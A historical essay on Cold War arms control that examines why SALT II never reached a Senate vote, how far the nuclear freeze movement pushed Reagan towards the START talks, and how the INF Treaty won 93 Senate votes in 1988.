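Few senators could judge the treaty for themselves. "It hurts your head," said Lawton Chiles, a Florida Democrat, who explained that most senators looked for a colleague they could trust. Carter therefore needed a legislator recognized as an expert, whose approval would persuade others that the agreement was safe. The Joint Chiefs supported SALT II as "modest but useful", but their support did not satisfy the hawks.

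Carter had tried for two years to win Jackson's support. Vance had agreed to meet Jackson's arms control subcommittee every two weeks, and General Edward Rowny, an ally of Jackson's, had stayed on as the Joint Chiefs' representative at the talks. But just before the Vienna summit, Rowny resigned and Jackson compared the treaty to the appeasement of Hitler at Munich.

Baker was preparing to run for president in 1980. In May 1979 two White House aides predicted that he would look for a way to support SALT II while exacting "a huge and well-publicized price" from Carter. He had offered that spring to act as an honest broker between the White House and sceptical moderates, but the administration turned him down. On 27 June he came out against the treaty. Platt concedes that Baker might have opposed it anyway, given his ambitions and his earlier vote on Panama.

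That left Nunn, who was less conservative than Jackson's admirers might have wished but knew military affairs well. White House aides believed that several undecided senators would follow him. His main concern was the defence budget, and when hearings opened in July he said he would support SALT II only if Carter increased it substantially. On 2 August he and two colleagues asked for growth of at least 4 to 5 per cent a year after inflation, while Carter had proposed 3 per cent.

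Henry Kissinger likewise told senators that the United States should seek cooperation with Moscow while building enough military strength to preserve the balance of power. After a month of hearings, the treaty's chances looked better, according to Time's *Kissinger's testimony helps concentrate an emerging consensus*.

Kreps and colleagues call the concessions a dovish president must make at home a "ratification premium". Carter was reluctant to make them because inflation was high and Nunn wanted more money than the Pentagon had requested. A larger defense budget could also lose votes on the left. In March, three senators, George McGovern, Mark Hatfield and William Proxmire, had urged Carter not to violate the spirit of SALT by building up weapons the treaty did not cover. McGovern complained that both countries would have more than tripled their nuclear warheads between the start of SALT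 and the treaty's expiry. To keep his vote, the Foreign Relations Committee unanimously backed a declaration calling for yearly reductions in SALT III.

Carter conceded part of the increase in October and the rest on 12 December. In *United States Defense Policy Remarks to Members of the Business Council* (Carter 1979), he promised that funding authority for defence would grow, after inflation, by more than 5 per cent in 1981 and by an average of more than 4½ per cent a year over five years. This was within Nunn's range. But funding authority is permission to commit money, some of which the Pentagon spends in later years, and Carter promised that actual spending would rise by only a little over 3 per cent in 1981.

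Five days later Nunn and eighteen other senators wrote to Carter, warning of "ongoing slippage" in America's military position and raising doubts about some of the treaty's terms. Carter replied the same day in *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty Letter to 19 Members of the Senate* (1979), thanking them for commending his defence plan. By mid-December he had met much of Nunn's demand on the budget, but this had not secured the nineteen votes.

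### The autumn of 1979

At the end of August, a dispute within the government over whether Soviet troops in Cuba were a combat unit became public. The brigade had been there since the 1962 missile crisis. Carter called the situation unacceptable but accepted it when Moscow would not remove the troops. The brigade had no bearing on the number of Soviet missiles, but it still hurt the treaty, according to the political scientist Dan Caldwell, whose work Kreps and colleagues draw on. The affair delayed the Senate's hearings, reduced confidence in Carter, and made senators wonder what else American intelligence might have missed.

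Opponents could now argue more easily for linkage. Senator Jake Garn, a Utah Republican, made that case in September in *The Suppression by the U.S. Government of Information Concerning Soviet SALT Violations* (Imprimis, 1979). He refused to judge the treaty "in a vacuum", apart from Soviet military activity abroad and the state of American defences. Carter, who had deliberately kept the SALT talks separate from his other disputes with Moscow, answered that arms limits mattered most when relations were bad.

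The Foreign Relations Committee began considering amendments on 15 October. Some only instructed the president, and others required him to inform Moscow of an American view. A third kind, known as "killer" amendments, needed Soviet agreement and would have reopened the negotiations. Eight of the fifteen members, including Joseph Biden, united against every killer amendment. The Republicans complained that officials dominated the sessions, so the committee hired Rowny to sit at the witness table and argue against the treaty.

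In late October the Senate majority leader, Robert Byrd, endorsed the treaty and predicted a vote before the end of the year (Guidry, 1979, *SALT Survives Tough Test, Picks Up Support of Byrd*). In November, after militants had taken Americans hostage at the embassy in Tehran, the Senate Foreign Relations Committee approved SALT II by 9 votes to 6. This was a victory for Carter, but only 60 per cent of the committee had supported the treaty, and he needed two-thirds of the Senate.

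The timetable then slipped. *Senate SALT Debate Not Seen Likely to Begin This Year* reports that Byrd thought it only "marginally likely" that debate would open before the planned adjournment on 21 December. A tax bill was taking up time, and the Armed Services Committee wanted a week or so to study five-year projections of military spending. Carter's bargaining over the defence budget, which was meant to win support for the treaty, was therefore also delaying the vote.

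In a December report written by Jackson, the Armed Services Committee called the treaty in its existing form "not in the national security interests" of the United States and demanded major changes. According to the opponents' article in The Christian Science Monitor, ten members supported the report, none opposed it and seven abstained. Kreps and colleagues write that Nunn voted against releasing it and was said to be leaning towards ratification. Both accounts can be true if the committee voted separately on the report and on its release.

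### Afghanistan and the request to delay

Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan in the last week of December. On 3 January 1980 Carter asked Byrd to delay the debate. The White House (1980) said he still considered ratification in the national interest but that the invasion had made it "inappropriate at this time". The treaty stayed on the Senate's calendar, although many later accounts say Carter withdrew it.

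*Arms Pact Outlook Called Dim Anyway* (Mohr, 1980) reports that Democratic leaders in the Senate had pressed Carter to request the delay so that Republicans could not claim to have forced a withdrawal. Baker claimed victory anyway, saying that an administration that had refused to connect the treaty to Soviet conduct had now "embraced linkage in a lavish way". Senator Gary Hart gave the simpler explanation that too many senators would have voted no.

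### Was the treaty already lost?

Caldwell concludes that the Senate would have approved SALT II if it had voted in mid or late August 1979. The timing is plausible, since Kissinger had just testified, Nunn had stated his conditions for supporting the treaty, and the Cuban brigade was not yet news. But the Senate could not have voted that month, because the Foreign Relations Committee was still holding hearings on 2 August and did not finish its work until November. Caldwell's judgement is therefore better evidence that the treaty once had enough potential support to pass than that Carter missed a chance to win.

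Rowny later recalled that the administration had only about 55 votes and that the treaty had been "dead in the water" for months before the invasion. He was a committed opponent, but informal polls of uncommitted senators, including one by The New York Times, had also pointed to a serious possibility of defeat even before the crises in Iran and Afghanistan.

Other estimates were more hopeful. Slocombe recalls that by late 1979 Carter was "cautiously optimistic" about reaching 67 votes. In December the F.A.S. Public Interest Report forecast that the treaty would probably pass in slightly altered form. It expected the administration to line up about 53 firm votes, enough to defeat hostile amendments, and then to win the remaining votes it needed by accepting a few changes that Moscow could tolerate. Rowny's count of 55 could be consistent with these estimates if it included only firm supporters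 and another dozen senators were still open to persuasion. If none of the nineteen senators who signed the December letter was among Rowny's 55, Carter needed twelve of them.

Oyos reasonably judges it too close to call whether Carter could have won twelve. Nunn seemed to be moving towards support, but he had signed the letter too, and every month of delay had brought worse news. The invasion removed the chance that he and others would accept the treaty in exchange for more defence spending, because few of them wanted to vote for it while Soviet troops were occupying a neighbouring country.

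SALT II was still waiting for a vote in January 1980 because of delays that predated the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, said a year later that the Senate would "probably" have approved the treaty if negotiators had finished eight to twelve months earlier. Much of the delay came from Carter's own choices, especially his ambitious proposal of March 1977 and his decision to recognise China before completing SALT II. Both choices had merits, but the treaty depended on undecided hawks, so Soviet behaviour could always endanger it, and the longer it waited, the more likely a new crisis became.

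### Keeping the limits without a vote

Ronald Reagan, who called for scrapping the treaty, won the presidency in November 1980. In a Harris poll soon afterwards, 64 per cent agreed with him that the two countries should start again on a new agreement. At a meeting on 20 November, Carter urged him to honour the treaty's terms in the meantime. Reagan largely did so, announcing in May 1982 that he would not undercut the SALT agreements if Moscow showed equal restraint.

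Both countries largely kept to the numerical limits, though Reagan accused Moscow in 1984 and 1985 of violating its commitment to observe the treaty. *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)* reports that on 26 May 1986 he announced that the United States would no longer base its forces on the SALT limits. Even if the Senate had approved the treaty, it would have expired five months earlier. In a document held by The American Presidency Project, his administration argued that the limits had restrained little, since Soviet missile warheads had risen from about 5,000 in 1979 to more than 9,000.

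On 28 November 1986 the United States exceeded the SALT II limits by equipping another B-52 bomber with cruise missiles. The Los Angeles Times' *57 Senators Urge Reagan to Return to Limits of SALT II* reports that 47 Democrats and 10 Republicans signed a letter asking Reagan to reverse the decision. They were a majority of the Senate, but ten fewer than Carter had needed to ratify the treaty.

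## Did the nuclear freeze movement push Reagan towards negotiation?

Reagan took office in January 1981 intending to rearm first and negotiate later. Détente's most effective critics had been hawks, but Reagan faced a mass movement that came mainly from the left. It demanded a nuclear freeze, meaning a mutual, verified halt to the testing, production and deployment of nuclear weapons. The movement probably led Reagan to negotiate sooner than he had planned, but it had little effect on what his negotiators asked for.

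### Forsberg's proposal

Randall Forsberg, a defence researcher in Massachusetts, wanted a goal that the scattered American peace groups could share. Several of them already favoured an American moratorium on producing and deploying nuclear weapons. According to Wittner's *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*, she told a meeting of activists in December 1979 that most Americans would agree with them if they asked the Soviet Union to stop as well. She published her four-page "Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race" in April 1980. The halt would also cover missiles and new aircraft designed mainly to carry nuclear weapons, and reductions would come later. Forsberg assumed that the two arsenals were roughly equal, so neither country would lose by stopping.

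President Johnson had suggested a nuclear freeze in the 1960s, and Senator Mark Hatfield, an Oregon Republican, proposed one in 1979 as an amendment to SALT II. Forsberg made it into something ordinary people could campaign for. Time's *Thinking About The Unthinkable* quoted her as saying that it "had to be simple, effective and bilateral in order to involve people". SALT II's ceilings had confused even senators, but a freeze could be described in one sentence on a ballot paper. The Heritage Foundation's *The Hard Facts the Nuclear Freeze Ignores* (1982) also described simplicity as a key selling point, but objected that voters were choosing between slogans.

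A freeze would have been harder to carry out than to explain. Forsberg argued in *Scientific American* that it had to be complete to be easy to verify, because a single new missile would prove a violation of a total production ban, whereas under a ceiling inspectors would have to count every missile. *Nuclear Freeze*, a briefing for Congress by Lowenthal and Freedman (1982), was less confident. They thought production would be difficult to monitor, and Moscow had often resisted on-site inspection.

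A freeze would also have preserved each side's existing advantages, and the Soviet Union had modernised its nuclear force more recently. Reagan objected that it would prevent him from replacing vulnerable American weapons with the MX missile, the B-1 bomber and new submarines.

### From town meetings to Central Park

The freeze won its first votes on the day Reagan was elected in November 1980, when 59 of 62 towns in western Massachusetts approved it. They included 30 of the 33 communities there that Reagan carried, according to Maar's *A Force to be Reckoned With*, a study based on White House papers. Organisers then put their national headquarters in St. Louis, well away from the East Coast peace groups, to appeal to the political mainstream.

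Reagan's officials helped the freeze campaign by talking about fighting and surviving a nuclear war. In March 1982, 159 of 180 Vermont town meetings endorsed a freeze. On 12 June, nearly a million people rallied for it in New York, the largest political demonstration in American history until then. The campaign also delivered petitions with more than 2.3 million signatures to the American and Soviet missions to the United Nations.

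Wisconsin's voters approved a freeze in September 1982, and voters in eight of nine other states did so in November, with only Arizona rejecting it. The measure passed by 52 per cent to 48 in California, Reagan's home state, where he had campaigned against it. Wittner estimates that these referendums, with those in 37 cities and counties and the District of Columbia, covered about a third of the American electorate.

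National polls showed even stronger support. Five surveys in 1983 found an average of 72 per cent in favour and 20 per cent opposed. But support depended on the terms. In a New York Times/CBS poll in June 1982, 72 per cent supported a freeze at existing levels, and only 30 per cent would support one that gave the Soviet Union an advantage, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *US public yes on freeze, no on Soviet advantage* (1982). Reagan was telling voters that a freeze would give the Soviets an advantage. The Heritage Foundation added that two decades of surveys showed Americans opposed to any agreement that trusted Moscow to police itself. These views allowed opponents to attack the freeze without defending an arms race.

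### The charge that Moscow was behind it

Reagan also attacked the movement's origins. In October 1982 he told veterans that people who wanted "the weakening of America" were manipulating honest supporters of the freeze. In November he said that "foreign agents" had helped instigate the campaign. He cited two Reader's Digest articles and a report by the House Intelligence Committee as evidence.

The committee's chairman, Massachusetts Democrat Edward Boland, contradicted him, saying that FBI and CIA officials had found "no evidence" that the Soviets directed, managed or manipulated the movement. The FBI's report, declassified in March 1983, confirmed this. In The Christian Science Monitor's *Reagan's remarks and a rebuttal*, Forsberg pointed out that Reagan had accused Moscow only of trying to infiltrate the campaign, not of succeeding.

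The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, endorsed a mutual freeze in May 1982, a move that the American arms control director, Eugene Rostow, called "a grandstand play", according to the wire report *Brezhnev endorses mutual freeze proposal*. But Forsberg had written her proposal for her own reasons, and Soviet approval did not give Moscow control over the people who campaigned for it.

The accusation may still have damaged the movement somewhat. A poll for Time after the November votes found that 32 per cent of Americans considered the movement a genuine grass-roots drive, down from 38 per cent in June. More than half thought it consisted mostly of habitual protesters.

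### The votes in Congress

Hatfield and Senator Edward Kennedy, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced a freeze resolution in March 1982. Henry Jackson and John Warner, a Virginia Republican, offered an alternative that would reduce both arsenals to equal levels and then freeze them. The alternative soon had 61 Senate sponsors, according to Time's *Congress and the White House agonize over arms control*. Reagan endorsed it, which allowed him to support a freeze in principle while continuing to build weapons. Alexander Haig, then secretary of state, recalled in his memoirs that he had opposed any promise of a freeze because the public would hear only the word "freeze".

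The 1982 results below come from Lowenthal and Freedman, and the 1983 results come from Voteview's *98th Congress, House, Vote 83* and The Christian Science Monitor's *News In Brief* (1983).

| Date | Vote | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June 1982 | Senate Foreign Relations Committee backs reductions without mentioning a freeze | 12–5 |
| 23 June 1982 | House Foreign Affairs Committee backs a freeze and approval of SALT II | 28–8 |
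| 5 August 1982 | House replaces that text with reductions first, freeze later | 204–202 |
| 4 May 1983 | House passes a freeze resolution | 278–149 |
| 31 October 1983 | Senate kills Kennedy's freeze amendment | 58–40 |

If one member had switched sides in August 1982, the tie would have defeated the substitute. The larger majority in 1983 meant less than it appeared to, because the resolution was not binding and left the negotiators to decide "when and how" to achieve a freeze. Reagan's supporters also added a condition that any freeze would lapse if reductions did not follow within a set time, according to NZPA-Reuter's *Symbolic freeze vote tied to arms cuts*.

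### Why talks began in June 1982

Reagan first proposed new talks on long-range weapons, the Strategic Arms Reduction Talks (START), in November 1981, but months passed without a detailed American offer. In April 1982, according to *Negotiating Primacy* (2025), a history of those talks, Haig told Reagan that he needed "a dramatic [arms control] proposal to reverse the momentum of the peace movement". Haig added that a proposal would help get the defence budget through Congress. Reagan announced his terms on 9 May, and negotiations opened on 29 June.

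Haig's advice is the best evidence that the movement affected policy, because he gave it in private and before the decision. That month the national security adviser, William Clark, also wrote that the freeze might be the administration's most important national security "opportunity and challenge". In *Strategic Arms Reduction Talks (START)*, a report for Congress that December, Wrenn (1982) judged that protest in Europe and America appeared to have hastened the move from study to negotiation. Wrenn also noted that Reagan had gone ahead despite Soviet conduct in Afghanistan and Poland, a significant departure from linkage.

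But the terms owed little to the protesters. Each country would have kept about 5,000 missile warheads on no more than 850 missiles, with at most half the warheads on ICBMs. The Soviet Union would have had to remove about 3,000 of its 5,500 ICBM warheads. The United States had only 2,152, so it could have kept them all, though it would have had to remove 2,452 warheads from submarines. A second phase would have cut Soviet throw-weight from about 11 million pounds to about 4 million. The United States could have gone ahead with all its new weapons.

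Critics called the plan a ruse to quiet the public while the United States rearmed. Officials replied that it targeted the weapons most useful for a surprise attack, and that Moscow could defend its own interests in the negotiations. Whatever the officials' motives, the plan gave Soviet negotiators little reason to accept it, and they left the talks in December 1983.

European protest had an earlier effect. NATO planned to station American cruise and Pershing II missiles in western Europe, where huge crowds protested against them. In November 1981 Reagan offered to cancel the missiles if the Soviet Union scrapped its own intermediate-range missiles, a plan known as the "zero option". That evening Richard Burt of the State Department told the British activist Mary Kaldor that the idea had come from the protesters' banners, according to a History News Network article. Burt was joking, but the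 offer did meet the protesters' demand, on terms many observers expected Moscow to refuse. The American missiles arrived in November 1983. Four years later the same idea became the basis of the INF Treaty.

### The MX bargain

Reagan also needed Congress to vote every year to fund the MX missile. It carried at least ten accurate warheads, and nobody had found a safe and popular place to put it. In December 1982 the House voted to cut the money for producing it. *Negotiating Primacy* gives freeze activists part of the credit for defeating Reagan's latest plan for basing it, in closely packed silos.

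The freeze movement was only one of the causes. In March 1982, before the movement reached its height, a Senate subcommittee voted 9–0 to withhold money for producing the missile until Reagan chose a suitable base. Even hawks who wanted the missile could object to putting it where Soviet warheads could destroy it.

In January 1983 Reagan appointed a commission under Brent Scowcroft, Ford's former national security adviser, to find a compromise. In April it recommended 100 MX missiles, a small mobile missile with one warhead, and a new effort at arms control. Small missiles would make poorer targets because each successful hit would destroy only one warhead. But Reagan's START offer discouraged single-warhead missiles, because a side that deployed the full 5,000 warheads on the permitted 850 missiles would have an average of nearly six on each.

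Moderate Democrats could therefore offer votes for the MX in return for changes to the American negotiating position. Reagan relaxed his proposed limit of 850 missiles in June 1983. In October he adopted the "build-down", a plan from senators of both parties for each country to retire more warheads than it added. The plan let moderates support both modernisation and reductions, and the Senate signalled its approval by rejecting the freeze that month.

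Reagan gained more than the moderates in Congress did when they backed MX funding in return for changes to his START position. Maar notes that Congress authorised money for the MX the week after the House passed its freeze resolution. *Negotiating Primacy* describes those changes to the START position as "mostly cosmetic" and the MX funding as a crucial victory over the freeze movement. The moderates secured a smaller programme, but they had bargained over how to modernise the arsenal, while the activists wanted to stop modernisation.

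### The 1984 election

Reagan's aides also worried about his re-election. Robert McFarlane, who became national security adviser in 1983, later told Wittner that they had seen the freeze as "a serious partisan political threat" for 1984. In spring 1982 McFarlane and David Gergen, the White House communications director, organised a group to oppose the freeze. Aides were particularly concerned about Catholics, whose votes Reagan had won by only 47 per cent to 46 in 1980. In November 1982 the Catholic bishops were debating a letter that condemned the arms race, and an unsigned memorandum that circulated in the administration proposed using the issue of abortion to divide their supporters.

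Reagan changed what he said about nuclear war well before the campaign. In April 1982 he began saying that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", and told protesters that he was with them. In March 1983, while the House was debating the freeze, he announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a plan to shoot down missiles from space. Eight months earlier, his ally the physicist Edward Teller had written to him that such technology would be "a uniquely effective reply" to freeze supporters. The letter does not prove that Reagan chose SDI to counter the freeze movement.

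George Shultz, Haig's successor, wrote in his memoirs that Reagan told him in autumn 1983 that he might go to see the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, and propose abolishing all nuclear weapons if "arms control remains an issue". Reagan was thinking about politics, but he could have satisfied voters with far less than abolition.

The electoral threat faded before the 1984 election. In September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, which made agreements with Moscow less attractive, and press coverage of the freeze fell sharply after 1983. The Democrats put the freeze in their 1984 platform, but their candidate, Walter Mondale, did not make arms control a defining issue, and Reagan won easily. His aides could not have known in 1982 that the threat would fade, so their fear of the freeze may have affected policy even though voters never punished him.

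### How much credit does the movement deserve?

Jeffrey Knopf, a political scientist who had interned for a group opposing the MX missile, gives the movement limited but definite credit. *Activism and the Prevention of Nuclear War* (Knopf 2018) argues that protest can force a government to take up arms control but has little influence on the details once serious talks begin. This fits the archival record of 1982 well. His earlier *Domestic Sources of Preferences for Arms Cooperation* (Knopf 1998) objected that scholars often treated domestic politics only as an obstacle to agreement. The fate of SALT II encourages that view, but the opening of START is evidence against it.

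Wittner makes the much stronger claim that the movement and Gorbachev together "boxed in" Reagan and his successor, George Bush. Part of the argument is that the movement influenced Gorbachev, who met Western activists often and said in 1988 that his "new thinking" had absorbed the demands of antiwar groups. He had reason to flatter Western audiences, but he also stopped Soviet nuclear tests unilaterally, as the activists had urged. Maar lists David Meyer's *A Winter of Discontent* (1990) among the works that consider the freeze effective, and books by J. Michael Hogan and Christian Peterson among those that do not. Maar thinks politicians adopted the movement's language and diluted its demands.

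Other historians, including Paul Lettow and Martin and Annelise Anderson, credit Reagan's own hatred of nuclear weapons for his move towards negotiation. His remark to Shultz supports this view. But he already hated them before 1982, when he was in no hurry to negotiate, so this alone cannot explain the timing. Knopf suggests that the freeze movement helped bring out this hatred.

Bush credited the arms build-up, saying in 1992 that "we didn't listen to the nuclear freeze crowd," according to Wittner's *Reagan and Nuclear Disarmament*. The historian John Lewis Gaddis has argued something similar, while Gorbachev and the former ambassador Anatoly Dobrynin denied that American power had overawed them. Soviet planners were certainly worried. *Negotiating Primacy* reports that they estimated that by 1979 only about 300 of their ICBMs would survive an American first strike. That gave Soviet leaders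 a reason to want limits, but those before Gorbachev had the same reason and still walked out of the talks.

Gorbachev's rise to power in March 1985 best explains why agreement became possible. The two governments had already agreed in January to resume talks, but he was willing to make concessions that his predecessors had refused. The American freeze movement was in decline by then, so its influence on the later treaties is much harder to trace than its influence on the opening of the START talks.

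The movement never won the freeze agreement it was created to demand. In 1987 its national organisation merged with an older disarmament group. Wittner counts it as a victory that both countries had stopped testing, developing and deploying nuclear weapons by the early 1990s. But by then the United States had put into service the MX missile, the B-1 bomber and the Trident II submarine missile, all of which a freeze in 1982 would have stopped.

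## How did the INF Treaty win 93 votes in the Senate?

On 27 May 1988 the Senate approved the INF Treaty by 93 votes to 5. It was the first US–Soviet nuclear arms treaty to win the Senate's consent since the ABM Treaty of 1972. Some conservatives attacked Reagan as fiercely as hawks had attacked Carter over SALT II, but they won over few senators. Reagan's reputation helped with Republicans, and most Democrats already wanted arms control. The terms were also much better for the United States than those of either SALT agreement.

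### What the treaty abolished

The treaty banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles, nuclear or conventional, with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The two countries had three years to destroy them. The totals below come from the National Security Archive (2019).

| Missiles destroyed | Soviet Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Intermediate range | 889 | 677 |
| Shorter range | 957 | 169 |
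| Total | 1,846 | 846 |

The most important Soviet missile on the list was the SS-20, a mobile weapon with three warheads that had alarmed western Europe since the mid-1970s. The United States gave up the Pershing II and the cruise missiles it had begun deploying in Europe in 1983. Together, these weapons carried only 3 or 4 per cent of the two countries' nuclear warheads. The treaty did not limit the long-range missiles and bombers that senators had argued about in 1979.

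Opponents of SALT had complained that satellites could not see inside a missile or a factory. The INF Treaty allowed on-site inspections. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty at a Glance*, each side first checked the other's inventory, and could then make up to 20 short-notice inspections a year for three years. American inspectors also lived outside a missile plant at Votkinsk, near the Urals, and Soviet inspectors did the same at Magna, Utah.

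Votkinsk was a difficult case because the plant also assembled the SS-25, a permitted long-range missile that looked much like the SS-20. The Los Angeles Times' *Senate Approves INF Treaty, 93-5* reported that Moscow agreed to open SS-25 shelters so American satellites could photograph what was inside. A total ban also simplified the inspectors' work, as Forsberg had argued when she proposed the freeze. By May 1991, American inspectors had watched the destruction of all 1,846 Soviet missiles, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

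The right to inspect ended in 2001. The United States accused Russia in 2014 of testing a banned cruise missile and withdrew from the treaty in August 2019.

### From the zero option to a treaty

Reagan's advisers had disagreed over the zero option, his November 1981 offer to trade the planned American missiles for the Soviet ones. Caspar Weinberger, the defense secretary, had told the National Security Council that October that it might need a bold plan "to capture world opinion". Alexander Haig, the secretary of state, objected that zero could not be a basis for negotiation and wanted to offer "the lowest possible number" instead. Reagan sided with Weinberger.

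In *The Treaty Power*, Joseph Biden, then a Democratic senator from Delaware, and John Ritch, a Senate aide, later described the proposal as pure public relations and said that officials originally considered it "non-negotiable". Granieri argues in *It's Only Easy in Retrospect* that Reagan meant the proposal seriously, because he hated nuclear weapons and thought rearmament would eventually make reductions possible. Weinberger's remark shows that publicity was one purpose, but Reagan also refused to soften the offer in October 1983, when some advisers wanted a new proposal to keep Soviet negotiators at the table.

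At Reykjavik in October 1986, Gorbachev accepted zero for Europe, with each country keeping 100 intermediate-range missile warheads elsewhere. He made this part of a package that also restricted SDI, Reagan's missile defence programme, and the summit ended without an agreement. In 1987 he gave way on one point after another:

- In February he separated the INF talks from SDI and long-range weapons.
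- In April he offered to abolish shorter-range missiles, in which the Soviet Union had a nine-to-one lead in warheads. He included 239 new SS-23s, although Soviet officials said their range was only 400 kilometres, too short for the treaty to cover.
- In July he gave up the remaining intermediate-range missiles in Asia.

In April Gorbachev also offered Secretary of State George Shultz a more thorough inspection system than the Americans were prepared for. He reasoned that because the Soviet Union had conceded so much, it had the greater need to know what the other side was doing. The last obstacle was 72 West German Pershing IA missiles with American warheads. Chancellor Helmut Kohl promised in August to dismantle them, and Reagan and Gorbachev signed the treaty in Washington on 8 December 1987.

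Reagan's advisers believed that American strength had forced these concessions. Vigil (2014), in *Elusive Equality*, objects that the largest ones came when Reagan was politically weakest. In November 1986 the public had learned that his administration was secretly selling arms to Iran, and that his staff had sent some of the profits to Nicaraguan rebels whom Congress had forbidden it to fund. Vigil gives more credit to Gorbachev's new ideas and to European leaders. Britain's prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, had written to Gorbachev that it made no sense to link INF to SDI, which was meant to stop long-range missiles.

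Soviet records support part of this account. On 25 February 1987 Gorbachev's adviser Alexander Yakovlev wrote to him that the right dominated the Reagan administration and that the scandal had weakened the president. Yakovlev concluded that only a major new offer could produce an agreement before Reagan left office. American domestic politics had often obstructed arms control, but this time it gave Moscow a reason to concede more. But Vigil's argument about timing concerns Reagan's popularity and leaves out American weapons. The Pershing IIs were still in Europe, within a few minutes' flight of Soviet targets, and Soviet commanders badly wanted them gone.

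### The conservative revolt

Howard Phillips, chairman of the Conservative Caucus lobbying group, and Richard Viguerie, who raised money for conservative causes by mail, formed an "Anti-Appeasement Alliance" to fight the treaty. Phillips called Reagan "a useful idiot for Soviet propaganda", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Conservatives Hit Reagan on Treaty*. On 25 January 1988 the Caucus placed an advertisement in The Washington Times that compared Reagan to Neville Chamberlain, Britain's prime minister at the time of the Munich Agreement, and claimed that the treaty would help Moscow "intimidate and dominate Western Europe". Unredacted (2010), the National Security Archive's blog, reproduces the advertisement.

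Jackson had made the same comparison with Munich before Carter signed SALT II. It did less damage to Reagan, partly because the people making it had opposed him before. The Los Angeles Times' *Arms Pact Sparks Disagreement* pointed out that Viguerie had backed two of Reagan's rivals for the 1980 nomination and that Phillips had criticised Reagan for years.

The magazine National Review was a more worrying opponent, because it had supported Reagan's rise. In May 1987, while the terms were still under negotiation, it ran the cover line "Reagan's Suicide Pact" over essays that included one by Nixon and Kissinger. Its editor, William F. Buckley, sent Reagan an early copy with a friendly letter. Buckley wrote that the doubters went well beyond the "knee-jerk Right" and included Haig and Jeane Kirkpatrick, who had both served in Reagan's cabinet.

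Nixon and Kissinger feared that removing the missiles without also cutting Soviet conventional forces would leave western Europe exposed. Those forces were larger than NATO's, and NATO relied on nuclear weapons to deter them. Kissinger also doubted that inspection would be reliable, and he lobbied Reagan against the zero option in spring 1987. Brent Scowcroft, who had led the commission on the MX, shared the concern about Europe.

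It was a serious argument, but NATO had managed without the Pershing II until 1983, and the treaty did not cover American nuclear-armed aircraft in Europe. The argument also became harder to make once NATO's governments had endorsed the terms in June 1987. Kissinger had opposed the zero option out of concern for Europe. But according to Hot Air's *Trump’s rejection of a key pillar of Reagan conservatism* (2018), he came to think that rejecting the treaty would be worse than accepting it, because rejection would cause a crisis in the alliance.

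The Republicans competing to succeed Reagan were divided. Representative Jack Kemp of New York argued against an agreement in *INF Arms Control*, a lecture to the Heritage Foundation (Kemp 1987). Haig, who was also running, criticised it too. Vice President George Bush supported the treaty and stood to gain from its success. Bob Dole of Kansas, the Senate Republican leader, at first said only that he wanted to study it. All the Democratic candidates were in favour, according to Time's *An Offer They Can Refuse*. Bush won the 1988 Republican nomination while defending an agreement with Moscow, twelve years after Reagan had nearly beaten a sitting president for the nomination by attacking détente.

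Reagan was not always tactful with his critics. Dole chided him at the White House for his remarks about them, and Senator Malcolm Wallop, a Wyoming Republican, called the remarks "offensive". The Spectator (1987) distinguished the hard right from a larger group of conservative Republicans with more measured doubts. Phillips had no vote, but Reagan needed the votes of this larger group, so he took a risk if his remarks offended them too.

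### What Democrats wanted in return

The Senate committees on Foreign Relations, Armed Services and Intelligence began examining the treaty in January 1988. Time reported at the start that no more than a dozen senators opposed it. Jesse Helms of North Carolina, the senior Republican on Foreign Relations, led the opponents. He complained that the treaty destroyed missiles but not their nuclear warheads. Officials replied that the United States had insisted on this to keep the nuclear material and to hide the warheads' design from Soviet inspectors.

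A veteran of the INF talks recalled in the Foreign Service Journal (2012) that Democrats, who had won control of the Senate in November 1986, wanted the treaty but did not want Republicans to get the credit in an election year, so they insisted that it had faults only they could correct. They sent the administration hundreds of questions. Sam Nunn, by then chairman of the Armed Services Committee, argued that a double negative in one clause would let Moscow go on making a key part of the SS-20. American negotiators went back to Geneva to settle the point with their irritated Soviet counterparts.

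The veteran considered most of this a waste of time. But the Los Angeles Times reported that the Senate had found flaws the administration had missed, and Shultz had to meet the Soviet foreign minister to resolve them. Nunn's objections also made his eventual approval more valuable to colleagues who relied on his judgement.

The Reagan administration had prepared the Senate better than Carter's had. A bipartisan group of senators had followed the Geneva talks as official observers, which Annenberg Classroom's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty Adopted* credits with easing approval. The Joint Chiefs raised no serious objection.

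### The quarrel over the ABM Treaty

The hardest bargaining in 1988 was about the ABM Treaty of 1972, which banned developing and testing missile defences in space. SDI would eventually require such tests. In October 1985 Robert McFarlane, Reagan's national security adviser, announced on television that the treaty did not apply to defences based on new technologies.

This "broad interpretation" came from Abraham Sofaer, the State Department's legal adviser. He said that the negotiating record, a mass of secret American memoranda from the SALT talks, showed that Moscow had never agreed to such a ban. At first he also claimed that Nixon's officials had told the Senate this in 1972. When senators showed that the officials had not, he blamed "young lawyers" on his staff.

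Sofaer then argued that a president need not be bound by everything officials had told the Senate. In the final version of his argument, their explanation of a treaty bound later presidents only if the Senate had "generally understood" it, "clearly intended" it and "relied upon" it. Biden and Ritch objected that nobody could prove what a hundred senators had intended or relied upon. The test would be hardest to meet on points that everyone had accepted without debate. Biden and Ritch were parties to the dispute, but Nixon agreed with them about the facts, telling newspaper editors in April 1988 that the Senate had heard the narrow interpretation and that there was "no question about that".

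Nunn published a long rebuttal of Sofaer in 1987, and Congress blocked any SDI test that depended on the broad interpretation. Senators still had to protect the INF Treaty from similar reinterpretation. If secret papers could change a treaty's meaning, senators needed to read them before voting, so Nunn, Byrd and others demanded the entire INF negotiating record. The administration handed it over, but the negotiator in The Foreign Service Journal doubted that any senator had reviewed it. A senator writing in The New York Review of Books warned that the treaty would fail unless his colleagues agreed not to use the record to argue over the treaty's meaning.

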